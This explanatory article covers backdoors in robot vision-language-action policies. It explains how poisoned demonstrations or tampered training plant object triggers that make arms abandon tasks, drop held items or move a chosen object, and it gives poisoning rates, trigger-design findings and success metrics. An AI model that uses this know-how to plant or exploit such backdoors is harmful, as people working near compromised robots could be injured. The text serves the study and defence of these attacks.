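# Physical objects as triggers for hidden behaviors in robot policies

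## How can an object in view come to control a robot's actions?

A visuomotor policy is a learned program that turns camera images, and often the robot's joint positions, into motor commands. Such policies now fold laundry, clear tables and assemble boxes. They usually learn from demonstrations. A person steers the robot through a task many times, and training adjusts the program until its commands match the person's. Anything visible that regularly accompanies an action in the recordings can come to control that action, even if it has nothing to do with the task. For example, if a red mug was on the table in every recording in which the arm let go of its load early, a policy trained on those recordings may open the gripper whenever a red mug comes into view.

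Somebody may have arranged the recordings to create this dependence, in which case it is a backdoor and the mug is its trigger. The dependence may also be an accidental result of how the data was produced. In both cases, the explanation starts with the training objective.

### Learning by imitation

The standard method is behavior cloning, which trains a policy to reproduce the actions recorded in demonstrations. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, write the objective, reduced here to a single task, as

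$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D}\Big[\sum_{t} \mathcal{L}\big(\pi(o_{\le t};T),\,a_t\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $T$ is the task, $o_{\le t}$ is everything the sensors recorded up to step $t$, and $a_t$ is the demonstrator's action at that step. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ penalizes departures from that action, for instance by using the negative log-likelihood that the policy assigns to it.

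The training objective compares the policy's predicted actions with the recorded ones. It doesn't measure whether the task was completed or which part of the image the policy relied on. Using any image feature that helps predict the recorded action therefore lowers the loss, whether that feature is the handle of the cup to be grasped or a sticker that merely coincides with a certain movement.

### From an image and an instruction to motor commands

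Most trigger experiments use vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are visuomotor policies that are built on a vision-language model and also take a written instruction. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes three parts that VLAs share. A vision encoder converts each camera image into a few hundred patch tokens, which are vectors that represent small regions of the image. A language-model backbone, typically with 2 to 7 billion parameters in open models, processes these tokens together with the words of the instruction. An action module turns the result into commands. A trigger object therefore enters the backbone in the same way as the object the robot is supposed to grasp, as some of the patch tokens.

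For a single arm, an action is usually seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for the change in rotation and one for the gripper. Models produce these numbers in two main ways.

One way treats them as words. *OpenVLA* (2024) presents an open model with 7 billion parameters that divides the range of each number into 256 bins, running from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training data, and overwrites the 256 least used tokens of its language model's vocabulary with these bins. A movement comes out as a string of seven tokens. Training minimizes the ordinary next-token loss of language models,

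$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} = -\sum_{k}\log p_\theta\big(z_k \mid z_{<k},\,o,\,\ell\big)$$

where $z_k$ is the $k$-th action token, $o$ the observation and $\ell$ the instruction.

The other way, flow matching, keeps the numbers continuous. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, attach a smaller network of 300 million parameters, the action expert, to a vision-language model of 3 billion. Training takes a recorded sequence of actions $A$ and random noise $\varepsilon$ of the same shape and blends them into $A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\varepsilon$, with $\tau$ between 0 and 1. The network $v_\theta$ then learns the direction that leads from the noise to the recorded actions:

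$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau,\varepsilon}\,\big\| v_\theta(A^{\tau},\tau,o,\ell) - (A-\varepsilon)\big\|^2$$

At run time, the policy starts from pure noise and takes ten small steps along the predicted direction. It uses the image and the instruction at every step, so they determine which movement the noise turns into. Newer systems combine the two methods. For example, *π*0.6* (2025) describes training on action tokens and flow matching together. Both losses use the recorded action as the target, so neither method removes the basic weakness of behavior cloning.

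Many policies output an action chunk, a sequence of several future steps, each time the robot queries them. The original OpenVLA produced one step per query, which took 0.33 seconds on a data-center GPU. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) modified it to create OpenVLA-OFT, which generates eight steps at once on simulated tasks, and they had the robot execute all eight before the next query. π0 outputs chunks of 50 steps, or one second of motion at its top rate of 50 commands per second. When the robot executes full chunks, an object in view at the moment of a query can affect every step of the chunk, but an object that appears partway through has no effect on the robot's actions until the next query. The executed steps change the scene, and therefore the next image. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task and includes many queries.

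### Backdoors, adversarial patches and spurious cues

A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, put this as two conditions on the compromised policy $F'$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[F'(V,L)\neq A\big]\le\sigma \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[F'(V\oplus\tau,\,L)=A_{\text{adv}}\big]\ge\gamma$$

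$V$ is the sequence of images, $L$ the instruction and $A$ the correct series of actions. The symbol $\tau$ now stands for the trigger, $V\oplus\tau$ for the same scene with the trigger in it, and $A_{\text{adv}}$ for the actions the attacker wants. The first condition limits the error rate on clean inputs to at most $\sigma$. The second requires the trigger to work in at least a fraction $\gamma$ of cases. The first condition makes a backdoor hard to notice, because a policy that satisfies it passes ordinary acceptance tests.

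The equalities are too strict to apply literally to robots, because many different trajectories put the same can in the same basket. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the recorded trajectory as the correct one. In practice, experimenters count outcomes. They test the first condition with the clean success rate, which is the share of trigger-free rollouts in which the robot completes its task.

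The second condition allows for different attacker goals. *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors at run time, distinguishes attacks that only make the task fail, attacks that redirect the robot to another goal, and attacks that force one low-level action, such as opening the gripper while it holds a knife.

An adversarial patch can cause similar failures in a model that nobody has tampered with. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which compares adversarial and backdoor attacks, defines an adversarial attack as a carefully computed change to such a model's input. The attacker searches for a pattern that disrupts one model, and the pattern may not work on another. One such attack made every rollout fail on OpenVLA but only about 39% on SpatialVLA. In a backdoor attack, the attacker first picks an ordinary object, and training then makes the policy respond to it. Li and colleagues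 argue that backdoors suit attackers who want a specific long sequence of movements, because training can teach the model a new behavior.

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the action in the training data but is irrelevant to the task, and that nobody put there to cause harm. Kim and colleagues found this problem on a two-armed robot with several cameras, where policies relied on visual correlations and neglected the instruction. The policy's weights may look much the same whether a cue is spurious or planted by an attacker, but no attacker has tuned a spurious cue to have no effect during tests or knows in advance which object will set it off.

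### Three points of entry

An attacker can reach a policy through its demonstrations, its training process or its stored weights.

Demonstrations are the most open of the three. OpenVLA's training set consists of 970,000 demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, a community collection that pools more than 70 robot datasets. For their attack, GoBA, Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker who can add a small number of recordings to such a pool but doesn't control the training or know anything about the model. In their main experiments, they set the injection rate, $M/(N+M)$ for $M$ poisoned and $N$ clean demonstrations, to 10%.

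An attacker who controls training can do more than one who can only tamper with the data. *BadVLA* (2025) considers customers who outsource the expensive training of a VLA to a provider. The provider can insert samples and also alter the loss function or the optimization, so a customer who checks only the demonstrations they sent would find nothing wrong. Li and colleagues classify the BadVLA attack as data poisoning, while Zhou and colleagues group it with attacks that need access to the model.

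An attacker can also tamper with a model's finished weights. Anyone can download the weights of OpenVLA, for example, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and adapt them. In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) assume that a user deploys such a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) after an attacker has compromised it, either by poisoned fine-tuning or by injecting parameters directly. They test against one attack, INFUSE, which targets the parts of the model that later fine-tuning hardly changes.

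Where an attacker introduces the hidden behavior limits what a defender can inspect. Someone who assembles the training set can search it for odd demonstrations. The user in Fu and colleagues' scenario has no poisoned data and does not know the trigger, so they can examine only the policy's behavior and its internal activations.

### Pixels, simulated objects and real objects

A digital patch is a pattern of pixels pasted into the camera image. To use one at run time, an attacker needs access to the image stream between the camera and the policy. A physical trigger is an object or marking in the scene, and an attacker can use one just by putting it on the table. Its appearance changes with distance and viewing angle, and other objects or the robot's arm may partly hide it.

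Some papers call a trigger "physical" even when it exists only in a simulator, so a high success rate for a "physical trigger" may come from simulation alone. The BadVLA experiments compare a synthetic block of pixels with a red mug and a red stick, and Zhou and colleagues list the mug as a physical object although it is simulated. A simulator reproduces perspective and occlusion, but it renders the same clean mug every time, without the reflections, changing light and camera noise that come with a real one. Li and colleagues used both a popcorn container in simulation and a real blue cube in front of a real Franka arm.

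### The LIBERO benchmark

Most of the simulated results come from LIBERO, which Liu and colleagues built to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next. It has 130 tabletop manipulation tasks, each with a written instruction and 50 demonstrations that human operators recorded by steering the simulated arm. Work on VLAs generally uses four suites of ten tasks:

- LIBERO-Spatial always requires the robot to put a bowl on a plate, but there are two identical bowls and only their location tells them apart.
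- LIBERO-Object has a different object to pick up and place in each task.
- LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and their layout fixed and changes what the robot should do with them.
- LIBERO-Long, which many papers call LIBERO-10, consists of tasks with longer sequences of movements.

Kim and colleagues report that the original OpenVLA has an average clean success rate of 76.5% on these suites, compared with 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT.

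The simulator scores a rollout by checking conditions such as "the drawer is open" or "object A is in object B", and it ends the rollout once all of them hold. These checks automatically show whether the robot completed the instructed task, but not what it did if it failed.

### What counts as a successful attack

That gap is one reason "attack success rate" has no fixed meaning. An experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows how far the definitions can diverge. They trained OpenVLA on LIBERO-Goal with poisoned demonstrations in which the arm picks up a box with a toxic-material label and puts it down on the right side of the work surface. Without the box in the scene, the poisoned policy completed its instructed task in 80.5% of rollouts, compared with 79.2% for an unpoisoned OpenVLA. With the box present, the poisoned policy's completion rate fell to 2.5%.

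| What counts as success | Calculation | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The robot fails the instructed task | 100% − 2.5% | 97.5% |
| Performance falls relative to an unpoisoned policy | (1 − 2.5/79.2) × (80.5/79.2) | 98.4% |
| The robot reaches the attacker's goal | direct count | 53.0% |

The second row follows the formula in *BadVLA*,

$$\text{ASR}=\min\Big(1,\;\Big(1-\frac{S_{\text{trig}}}{\hat S_{\text{trig}}}\Big)\cdot\frac{S_{\text{clean}}}{\hat S_{\text{clean}}}\Big)$$

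where $S$ is the success rate of the poisoned policy and $\hat S$ that of an unpoisoned one, each with the trigger and without it. The calculation in the table assumes that the box does not bother an unpoisoned policy at all, and on that assumption it reproduces the figure Zhou and colleagues published.

Comparing with a baseline is sensible because an added object can lower a policy's success rate even without a backdoor. In the BadVLA experiments, adding a red mug to LIBERO-Goal lowered an unpoisoned policy's success rate from 98.3% to 95.0%. But the formula also raises the attack's score when the poisoned policy beats the baseline on clean inputs, which is why the 98.4% score exceeds the plain failure rate. On LIBERO-Long, the formula gives a value above 1, which is capped at 1, so the attack scores 100% even though the robot still finished its proper task in 1.1% of the triggered rollouts.

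Plain failure rates have a worse problem, because they count the policy's ordinary failures as successful attacks. Unpoisoned OpenVLA completes only 53.7% of rollouts on LIBERO-Long, so an attack that did nothing would score a 46.3% success rate. Li and colleagues raise the same objection to their own failure figures. They score some other attacks by how often the arm stays motionless throughout, which is yet another definition of attack success.

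The 53.0% rate for reaching the attacker's goal is the strictest of the three measures and the most informative about a targeted attack. In another 40.6% of rollouts, the arm went for the box but failed to grasp it or put it in the right place, and in 2.4% it touched nothing. π0, poisoned in the same way, failed its instructed task in every triggered rollout and reached the attacker's goal in 97.0%. The two models therefore look about equally compromised when judged by task failure, but their rates of reaching the attacker's goal differ by 44 percentage points. The choice of measure also affects how defenses are judged. A defense that made the arm fumble the box every time would cut the rate of reaching the attacker's goal to zero but could leave the task failure rate unchanged.

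## How do poisoned demonstrations teach a hidden behavior?

An attacker who can add recordings to a training set can plant a backdoor by demonstrating the unwanted behavior with an unusual object on the table. Ordinary behavior cloning then teaches the policy to repeat that behavior when the object is present. The attacker doesn't need to touch the training code, unlike the dishonest provider in *BadVLA*.

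### Why imitation learns the link

Suppose that a training set shows a robot putting a can of soup in a basket many times. In a share $\rho$ of the recordings, a box with a warning label stands next to the can, and the arm picks up the box instead. The instruction is the same throughout. To a policy that ignores the box, the same scene leads to two different movements, and the best it can do is to give each one a probability equal to its frequency. Under the token loss, its average loss at a step where the two movements need different tokens is

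$$H(\rho) = -\rho\ln\rho-(1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho)$$

A policy that takes the box into account can predict the correct movement every time, which reduces this loss to zero. So $H(\rho)$ is how much learning the link lowers the loss. It is about 0.33 when 10% of the recordings contain the box and still 0.06 when only 1% do. Real recordings are messier, and a large network could partly memorize the poisoned ones by other details, such as the exact path of the arm. But the box is the most obvious thing the poisoned recordings have in common, and it is visible from the first frame.

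The clean recordings don't discourage the link, because the box isn't in them and their loss is the same whether or not the policy has learned to respond to boxes. Only a recording that showed the box while the arm carried out the instructed task would discourage it. For several of their experiments, Zhou and colleagues chose a packaged cookie as the trigger because it never appears in LIBERO-Object. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) describes an attack that deliberately adds counterexamples. Its backdoor requires two signals at once, an unusual starting pose and a faint pattern over the camera image. Some demonstrations therefore show only one signal with normal actions, which teaches the policy that neither is enough alone.

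Even when the data contain no contradiction, the normal and hidden behaviors interfere with each other during training because they share the same weights. Each update changes the weights to reduce the loss on a few examples, and an update that helps with clean examples may undo part of what the model learned from poisoned ones. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the updates from clean and poisoned examples in OpenVLA-OFT when 1% of the demonstrations were poisoned. The two pointed in conflicting directions in 68% of comparisons. In *ATAAT*, Chen, Long and colleagues call this problem gradient interference and say it is why traditional backdoor methods fail on VLAs. A few poisoned recordings may therefore leave only a weak or partial backdoor.

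### GoBA and the toxic box

GoBA follows the soup-can scheme closely. Zhou and colleagues built BadLIBERO, a set of poisoned demonstrations that extends LIBERO. Human operators recorded them with a 3D mouse, following the original LIBERO protocol. The main part of the dataset has 12 demonstrations for each of the 40 tasks in the four suites. In each demonstration, the arm moves the toxic-material box to the right side of the work surface, although the instruction asks for something else, such as opening the middle drawer of a cabinet. A smaller part uses a cookie, a mug and a knife to study what makes a good trigger.

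For the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues mixed these recordings into the LIBERO data at an injection rate of 10%, trained OpenVLA and π0 on the result, and repeated every evaluation three times. They sorted the triggered rollouts into three levels:

- Level 1, "nothing to do": the arm mostly stays where it is and the gripper touches no object.
- Level 2, "try to do": the gripper touches the target object, but the arm fails to pick it up or to put it in the right place.
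- Level 3, "success to do": the robot completes the attacker's goal.

Rollouts in which the arm moves toward the instructed object fit none of these levels, so the shares may not add up to 100%. The table shows each poisoned policy's clean success rate, with the unpoisoned model's rate in parentheses, and the share of triggered rollouts that reached level 3.

| Suite | π0, clean success | π0, attacker's goal reached | OpenVLA, clean success | OpenVLA, attacker's goal reached |
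|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 97.5% (96.8%) | 95.1% | 86.0% (84.7%) | 57.9% |
| LIBERO-Object | 99.1% (98.8%) | 98.1% | 92.9% (88.4%) | 63.1% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 95.5% (95.8%) | 97.0% | 80.5% (79.2%) | 53.0% |
| LIBERO-Long | 87.3% (85.2%) | 97.9% | 58.9% (53.7%) | 59.6% |

On average, π0 reached the attacker's goal in 97.0% of triggered rollouts and OpenVLA in 58.4%. When the box was present, π0 failed its instructed task in every rollout and OpenVLA failed in 98.9%.

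In most cases, the poisoned policies had higher clean success rates than the unpoisoned ones, probably because the two sets of results aren't closely comparable. The unpoisoned rates are the same ones that Huang and colleagues list as previously published results, with a warning that evaluation protocols may differ. A gain of a few percentage points could easily come from a different training run. Still, the clean success rates would not alert a buyer to the backdoor.

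Zhou and colleagues link the gap between the two models to how they generate actions, which π0 does by flow matching and OpenVLA does token by token. Comparing only two models can't establish this, because they also differ in many other ways. Most of OpenVLA's failures were at level 2, which made up about 37% of its triggered rollouts. It had learned to go for the box but often fumbled it. When the trigger was a knife, the object the operators found hardest to grasp, OpenVLA reached the attacker's goal in only 25.6% of rollouts and stopped at level 2 in 59.0%.

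The same poisoned OpenVLA completed 92.9% of its instructed tasks on LIBERO-Object, so general clumsiness can't be the whole explanation. But it was trained on about 50 demonstrations of each of those tasks and only about five per task with the box. Later results also count against flow matching as the cause. When Huang and colleagues reran GoBA at an injection rate of 1%, OpenVLA-OFT, which doesn't use flow matching, reached the attacker's goal in 17.2% of rollouts, compared with 13.3% for π0, which does.

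### How few poisoned demonstrations are enough?

A LIBERO suite has 10 tasks with 50 clean demonstrations each, so $N = 500$. An injection rate of 10% means $M/(500+M)=0.1$, which gives $M\approx 55.6$. The procedure in GoBA gives every task the same whole number of poisoned demonstrations, rounding down, so each task gets five. The total is 50, for an actual rate of 9.1%. At 2%, each task gets one poisoned demonstration. At 1%, there are only five in total, so only half the tasks get one.

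Zhou and colleagues trained a policy at each of these rates:

| Injection rate | Poisoned demonstrations per task | Clean success | Instructed task failed with trigger | Attacker's goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 88.6% | 100.0% | 84.9% |
| 2% | 1 | 90.1% | 99.6% | 66.5% |
| 1% | 1 in half of the tasks | 91.2% | 56.9% | 22.9% |

They don't name the trigger they used here, so these figures shouldn't be set beside those for the toxic box.

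One poisoned recording per task, alongside 50 clean ones, was enough to make the robot abandon nearly every instructed task when the trigger appeared. Reducing the poisoned recordings from five to one lowered the rate at which the robot reached the attacker's goal by 18 percentage points, but barely changed how often it abandoned the instructed task. The policy needs very little data to learn to react to the trigger object, but more to learn the behavior the attacker wants.

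At a 1% poisoning rate, the backdoor worked only in the tasks that had received a poisoned demonstration. The measured overall failure rate of 56.9% is consistent with this. If the trigger always caused failure in the five poisoned tasks, and the other five failed at the policy's ordinary rate of 8.8%, the overall rate would be 54.4%. The policy in this experiment didn't carry its response to the object over to the unpoisoned tasks, so a tester who put the right object into one of them would have seen nothing unusual.

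### Which objects set off the backdoor?

An object that resembles the attacker's may also activate the backdoor. How likely this is depends on how closely an object must resemble the one in the poisoned recordings. Zhou and colleagues studied this on OpenVLA with LIBERO-Object and the packaged cookie, at an injection rate of 10%.

Zhou and colleagues first trained separate policies on cookies of different sizes and tested each policy with the size it had been trained on. The cookies ranged from a tenth to one and a half times the length of the original (0.1% to 337.5% of its volume). The robot reached the attacker's goal in 52.0% of rollouts with the smallest cookie, 49.3% with the original and 47.7% with the largest. They conclude that size has little effect on the attack, which is true if the attacker can choose the size before training.

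With one exception, policies responded only to a cookie of the size used in training. A policy trained on the original cookie, for example, didn't respond to one half as long. The exception was the policy trained on the largest cookie, which also responded to the original size. With the original cookie present, it failed its instructed task in 98.9% of rollouts and reached the attacker's goal in 47.9%.

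The packaging had more influence on how well the attack worked. The policy reached the attacker's goal in 62.3% of rollouts with the original packaging, 66.7% with plain black, 73.1% with random colored noise and 77.3% with plain white. Zhou and colleagues again swapped the versions after training. A policy trained on the original packaging also responded to the noise pattern, failing its instructed task in 93.2% of rollouts and reaching the attacker's goal in 56.5%. For a policy trained on the noise pattern and tested with the original packaging, the rates were 93.9% and 48.2%. Plain black and plain white packaging did not transfer like this. It's not obvious why a printed wrapper and random noise can substitute for each other, although both have a busy texture that the plain packages lack.

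These results suggest that a random household object is unlikely to set off such a backdoor. The clean rollouts also suggest this, since the policies went on with their tasks among ordinary LIBERO groceries and dishes. But the swap between wrapper and noise shows that an object the attacker never chose can work nearly as well as the intended one, and that human judgments of similarity are a poor guide to which object that will be. Every variant tested was also still a cookie package. *FlipVLA* (2026), which describes a different kind of attack, checks more directly by adding distractor objects that may share the trigger's color or shape.

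The simulator may partly explain why the policy responds only to a narrow range of trigger sizes. LIBERO's main camera doesn't move, so a trigger in roughly the same place always takes up about the same part of the image, and the policy isn't trained to recognize the object from closer up. *BEAT*, on backdoors in agents built on vision-language models, notes that object triggers are harder to implant than written ones because their appearance varies with viewpoint and lighting. An attacker whose recordings included that variation might get a trigger that works under more conditions, but the policy would presumably also respond to more objects by accident.

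In the standard poisoned recordings, the cookie is both the trigger and the object to pick up. When Zhou and colleagues instead had the arm pick up the instructed object and changed only where it should put it, the rate of reaching the attacker's goal fell from 62.3% to 49.3%. In 29.6% of rollouts, the arm touched nothing. The policy seems to learn the hidden behavior more easily when the trigger is also the object to pick up.

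Zhou and colleagues also placed extra cookies in the scene. A second one, far from the first, lowered the rate of reaching the attacker's goal to 55.0%, and a third one close to the original position lowered it to 27.2%. In some of these failures, the arm swung back and forth between two cookies. In others, it picked up the right cookie and then stopped moving. The researchers suggest that the policy treated the cookie still lying near the starting point as the one to pick up, and so never moved on to putting down the one the arm was holding. In all these cases, the robot still failed the instructed task 95.5% of the time, so a backdoor that misses the attacker's goal isn't necessarily safer for the people nearby.

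### Changing a single action

GoBA requires the policy to learn a whole new movement, but a less ambitious attack can change just one command at a critical moment. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained OpenVLA-OFT to drop whatever it was holding when a trigger appeared (*TabVLA*, later retitled *DropVLA*).

Xu and colleagues edited existing demonstrations from LIBERO-Spatial rather than recording new ones. They added a trigger to the steps in which the gripper was closed and changed the recorded gripper command from closed to open, leaving the other six numbers of the action unchanged. Editing a few scattered steps didn't work, because OpenVLA-OFT learns from chunks of several steps, and chunks with both altered and unaltered commands gave it conflicting targets. They therefore altered every closed-gripper step in the demonstrations they selected.

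The main trigger was a small red dot in the corner of the camera image, with or without the word "carefully" at the end of the instruction. During testing, it appeared once the robot had lifted an object 9 cm off the table. Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the gripper opened within 0.05 seconds. They trained three policies for each setting and report the average success rate:

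| Share of demonstrations poisoned | Dot only | Word only | Dot and word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 1.25% | 99.8% | 66.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.31% | 98.7% | 31.2% | 98.2% |

At the lowest rate, one of the 432 training demonstrations was poisoned. With the dot alone, clean success stayed between 98.5% and 99.2% at all three rates.

A single poisoned demonstration can have a large effect here because the policy has little to learn. It can already open the gripper, so the poisoned data only need to teach it when to do so. One edited recording also provides many examples, since roughly half of its steps contain the trigger. The dot always appears at the same spot in the image, which makes it a very easy cue to learn.

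The word was much less reliable at low rates. For each of the two lower figures, results across the three training runs had a standard deviation above 50 percentage points, which happens when some runs learn the backdoor almost perfectly and others not at all. Policies trained with both triggers came to rely on the dot. The dot alone made them drop the object every time, while the word alone did so in only 1% of rollouts, even though both had accompanied the altered command in every poisoned example. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model relies more on images because they vary far more than its instructions do. If so, an attacker loses little by leaving the instruction unchanged, and a defender who checks only the instructions will miss the more effective trigger.

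Xu and colleagues present the dot-only setting as a stand-in for an object placed in the scene, but in the simulation the dot is a digital patch, and its effect depended on its position. A policy trained on the dot alone dropped the object in 99.5% of rollouts when the dot was in its usual corner, 85.5% when it was at the bottom right and 0.5% when it was in the center. An unpoisoned policy met the same criterion for dropping the object in 3% to 4% of rollouts, so the dot had no effect in the center. A real sticker or cube rarely stays at one point in the image, especially in the view from a camera on the robot's wrist, so the near-perfect success rates may not carry over to real objects.

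The same policy responded equally well to a triangle, a dot twice the size and a dot that was 80% transparent. A reflection or a bit of red packaging in that corner of the image might therefore be enough to open the gripper, although nobody tested this with real scenes.

### Complete movements from 1% of the data

In November 2026, Huang and colleagues showed that an attacker with more control than in GoBA and DropVLA can use a very small number of poisoned demonstrations to steer a robot through a complete task as well as to interrupt it. The GoBA and DropVLA results alone would suggest that so few demonstrations suffice only for interruption. Huang and colleagues tested OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and its successor π0.5 on all four LIBERO suites, with five poisoned demonstrations per suite, or 1% of the data. The attacker's goal was usually to have the robot pick up an extra object, such as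 a cup, and put it on a plate. On average, the robot did this in 78.2% of triggered rollouts. Clean success was 3.8 percentage points below the published figures for the unpoisoned models.

Their method assumes an attacker who has full access to the model and controls its training, not one who can only add recordings. It adjusts the trigger object to suit the model and prevents the clean examples from overwriting what the poisoned ones teach. For OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Spatial, the full method reached the attacker's goal in 86.4% of rollouts. The rate was 20.4% with the original, unadjusted object, and 68.8% with the adjusted object but ordinary mixed training. The 78.2% average is therefore weak evidence of how well the attack would work for someone who can only upload demonstrations to a public dataset.

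The reruns of GoBA in the same study are a better guide to that case. With the same five demonstrations per suite and ordinary training, the four models reached the attacker's goal in only 7.7% to 17.2% of triggered rollouts on average, but the robots failed their instructed task in 73% to 94% of rollouts. Li and colleagues' BackdoorVLA attack, which also changes the instruction, reached the attacker's goal about as rarely as GoBA.

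To see where attempts failed, Huang and colleagues divided the movement into approaching, grasping, lifting, releasing and placing the object. On LIBERO-Spatial, the policies nearly always approached the trigger. OpenVLA-OFT, poisoned with five GoBA demonstrations, mostly failed at later stages, and the share of rollouts still on track fell by about 50 percentage points between lifting the object and releasing it.

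These reruns also complicate the earlier finding that the backdoor works only in tasks with a poisoned demonstration. The five poisoned demonstrations for OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Spatial came from five of the ten tasks. The GoBA-poisoned policy failed 13.8% of its rollouts without the trigger and 93.6% with it. If the trigger had affected only those five tasks, the failure rate with it would have been around 57%. An unpoisoned policy failed only 5.6% of the time with the object in view, so the object alone doesn't explain the difference. The response must have spread to tasks whose demonstrations were all clean. All ten tasks involve putting a bowl on a plate, which may have helped it spread.

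On LIBERO-Long, where the tasks have less in common, the same attack on the same model barely worked. The policy failed 43.4% of rollouts with the trigger and 41.8% without it. The poisoning mainly damaged ordinary performance, which a routine acceptance test would reveal.

Huang and colleagues also trained π0.5 to control a real arm, using their full method with 200 clean and two poisoned demonstrations for each of four tasks. When a blue cup was in the scene, the robot put it on the attacker's chosen plate in 46 of 80 trials and failed its instructed task in 72. Without the cup, the robot completed its task in 48 of 80 trials, compared with 50 for a policy trained only on clean data.

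## Can a hidden behavior be planted without poisoned demonstrations?

Someone who trains a policy for others, or can alter its stored weights, can plant a backdoor without any recordings of a robot misbehaving. Even a thorough search of the training demonstrations therefore can't rule one out. In most published experiments without poisoned demonstrations, the trigger only makes the robot fail, whereas the poisoned demonstrations in GoBA taught the robot a movement the attacker chose.

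### Separating the trigger inside the model

*BadVLA*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, describes how a dishonest training provider could plant a hidden behavior by splitting training into a separation stage and a recovery stage.

In the OpenVLA experiments, the separation stage changes only the layer that passes visual features to the language model. The provider keeps an untouched copy of the model for reference and makes a second version of each training image with the trigger in it. Training then minimizes

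$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{trig}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|f_\theta(x_i)-f_{\text{ref}}(x_i)\big\|^2-\alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|f_\theta(x_i')-f_\theta(x_i)\big\|^2$$

Here $x_i$ is a clean image with its instruction, and $x_i'$ is the same input with the trigger added. $f_\theta$ and $f_{\text{ref}}$ give the internal features of the model being trained and of the untouched copy, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms, neither of which includes actions. The first term keeps the features of clean images close to what they were. The second has a minus sign, so the loss falls as the features of triggered images move away from those of clean ones.

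The researchers measured the effect with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity between clean and triggered images fell from 0.98 to 0.21.

In the recovery stage, the provider freezes the altered layer and trains the rest of the model on clean demonstrations only, using the ordinary behavior-cloning loss. The language model and action module learn to use the layer's features for clean images. When the trigger appears in deployment, they receive features unlike any they were trained on and produce the wrong commands.

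Neither loss specifies what the robot should do instead, so the attacker controls when the robot fails but not how. In an example from *TMT*, the robot should put two cans in a basket, but the arm moves away from the cans when the trigger is in view. In the trajectories shown in *BadVLA*, the arm often starts normally and drifts off course as errors accumulate, so an observer may not notice anything at first.

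Removing the separation term left an average attack success rate of only 1.2%. Removing the term that holds clean features in place lowered average clean success to 74.2%. Without the recovery stage, the policy completed no tasks even when the trigger was absent. The separation stage must therefore disturb the features of clean images enough to break the original policy, despite the term meant to prevent this.

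### Results with a pixel block, a mug and a stick

The table gives averages over the four LIBERO suites. The attack success rate follows the *BadVLA* formula, which compares the backdoored policy with an untampered one.

| Trigger | Clean success, untampered | Clean success, backdoored | Success with trigger, untampered | Success with trigger, backdoored | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
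| Pixel block | 97.1% | 95.9% | 97.1% | 0.0% | 98.3% |
| Red mug | 97.5% | 96.7% | 95.0% | 1.3% | 97.8% |
| Red stick | 96.7% | 95.0% | 95.9% | 1.3% | 96.1% |

The success rates for individual suites come in steps of about 1.7 percentage points, which suggests only 60 rollouts per suite. The small losses in clean success could therefore be chance, but the collapse when the trigger is present is too large to be. The untampered policies did far better than the original OpenVLA does on these suites, so they were probably OpenVLA-OFT or something close to it.

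A pixel block that covered 1% of the image worked, though somewhat less reliably than a larger one. The block's position made little difference, but the red dot in the DropVLA experiments had no effect when it was in the center of the image.

Li and colleagues repeated the attack with a red mug on OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-fast, a version of π0 that outputs action tokens. Each model failed 98% to 99% of triggered rollouts on average. Some of these failures would have happened anyway. For example, SpatialVLA failed every triggered rollout on LIBERO-Long, but even without a trigger, the SpatialVLA policies that Li and colleagues trained for their own attack completed at most 23% of rollouts on that suite.

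### Why random actions failed as poison

*BadVLA* also tested ordinary data poisoning by adding the trigger to training images, pairing each of these images with a random action, and mixing them with clean data. The resulting policies completed no tasks in any suite, with or without the trigger. A variant that pushed the actions on triggered images as far as possible from the correct ones failed in the same way. The paper concludes that traditional data poisoning doesn't work on VLAs.

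That conclusion is too broad, since Zhou and colleagues planted a working backdoor with about five poisoned demonstrations per task. In their data, the box always appears with the same kind of movement, so a policy can learn to predict that movement from the box.

Random actions follow no rule that a policy could learn. If they are spread evenly over OpenVLA's 256 bins, the best possible prediction gives every bin the same probability, and the loss on these examples stays at $\ln 256\approx 5.5$ for each of the seven numbers in an action, however long training lasts. The poisoned examples keep producing updates in random directions, which disturb weights that the normal tasks also depend on.

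Even a small disturbance can make a robot policy fail, because a task can take hundreds of steps. A policy that made an unrecoverable mistake in 2% of its steps would complete fewer than 2% of 200-step tasks. The experiments don't test this explanation directly, but it accounts for both results.

Chen and colleagues instead blame gradient interference. They adapted BadVLA to work through poisoned data alone and tracked the updates from clean and poisoned examples while training OpenVLA. The cosine similarity between the updates stayed around −0.4, so they partly canceled out. The finished policy had a clean success rate of only 17.5% on LIBERO-Spatial.

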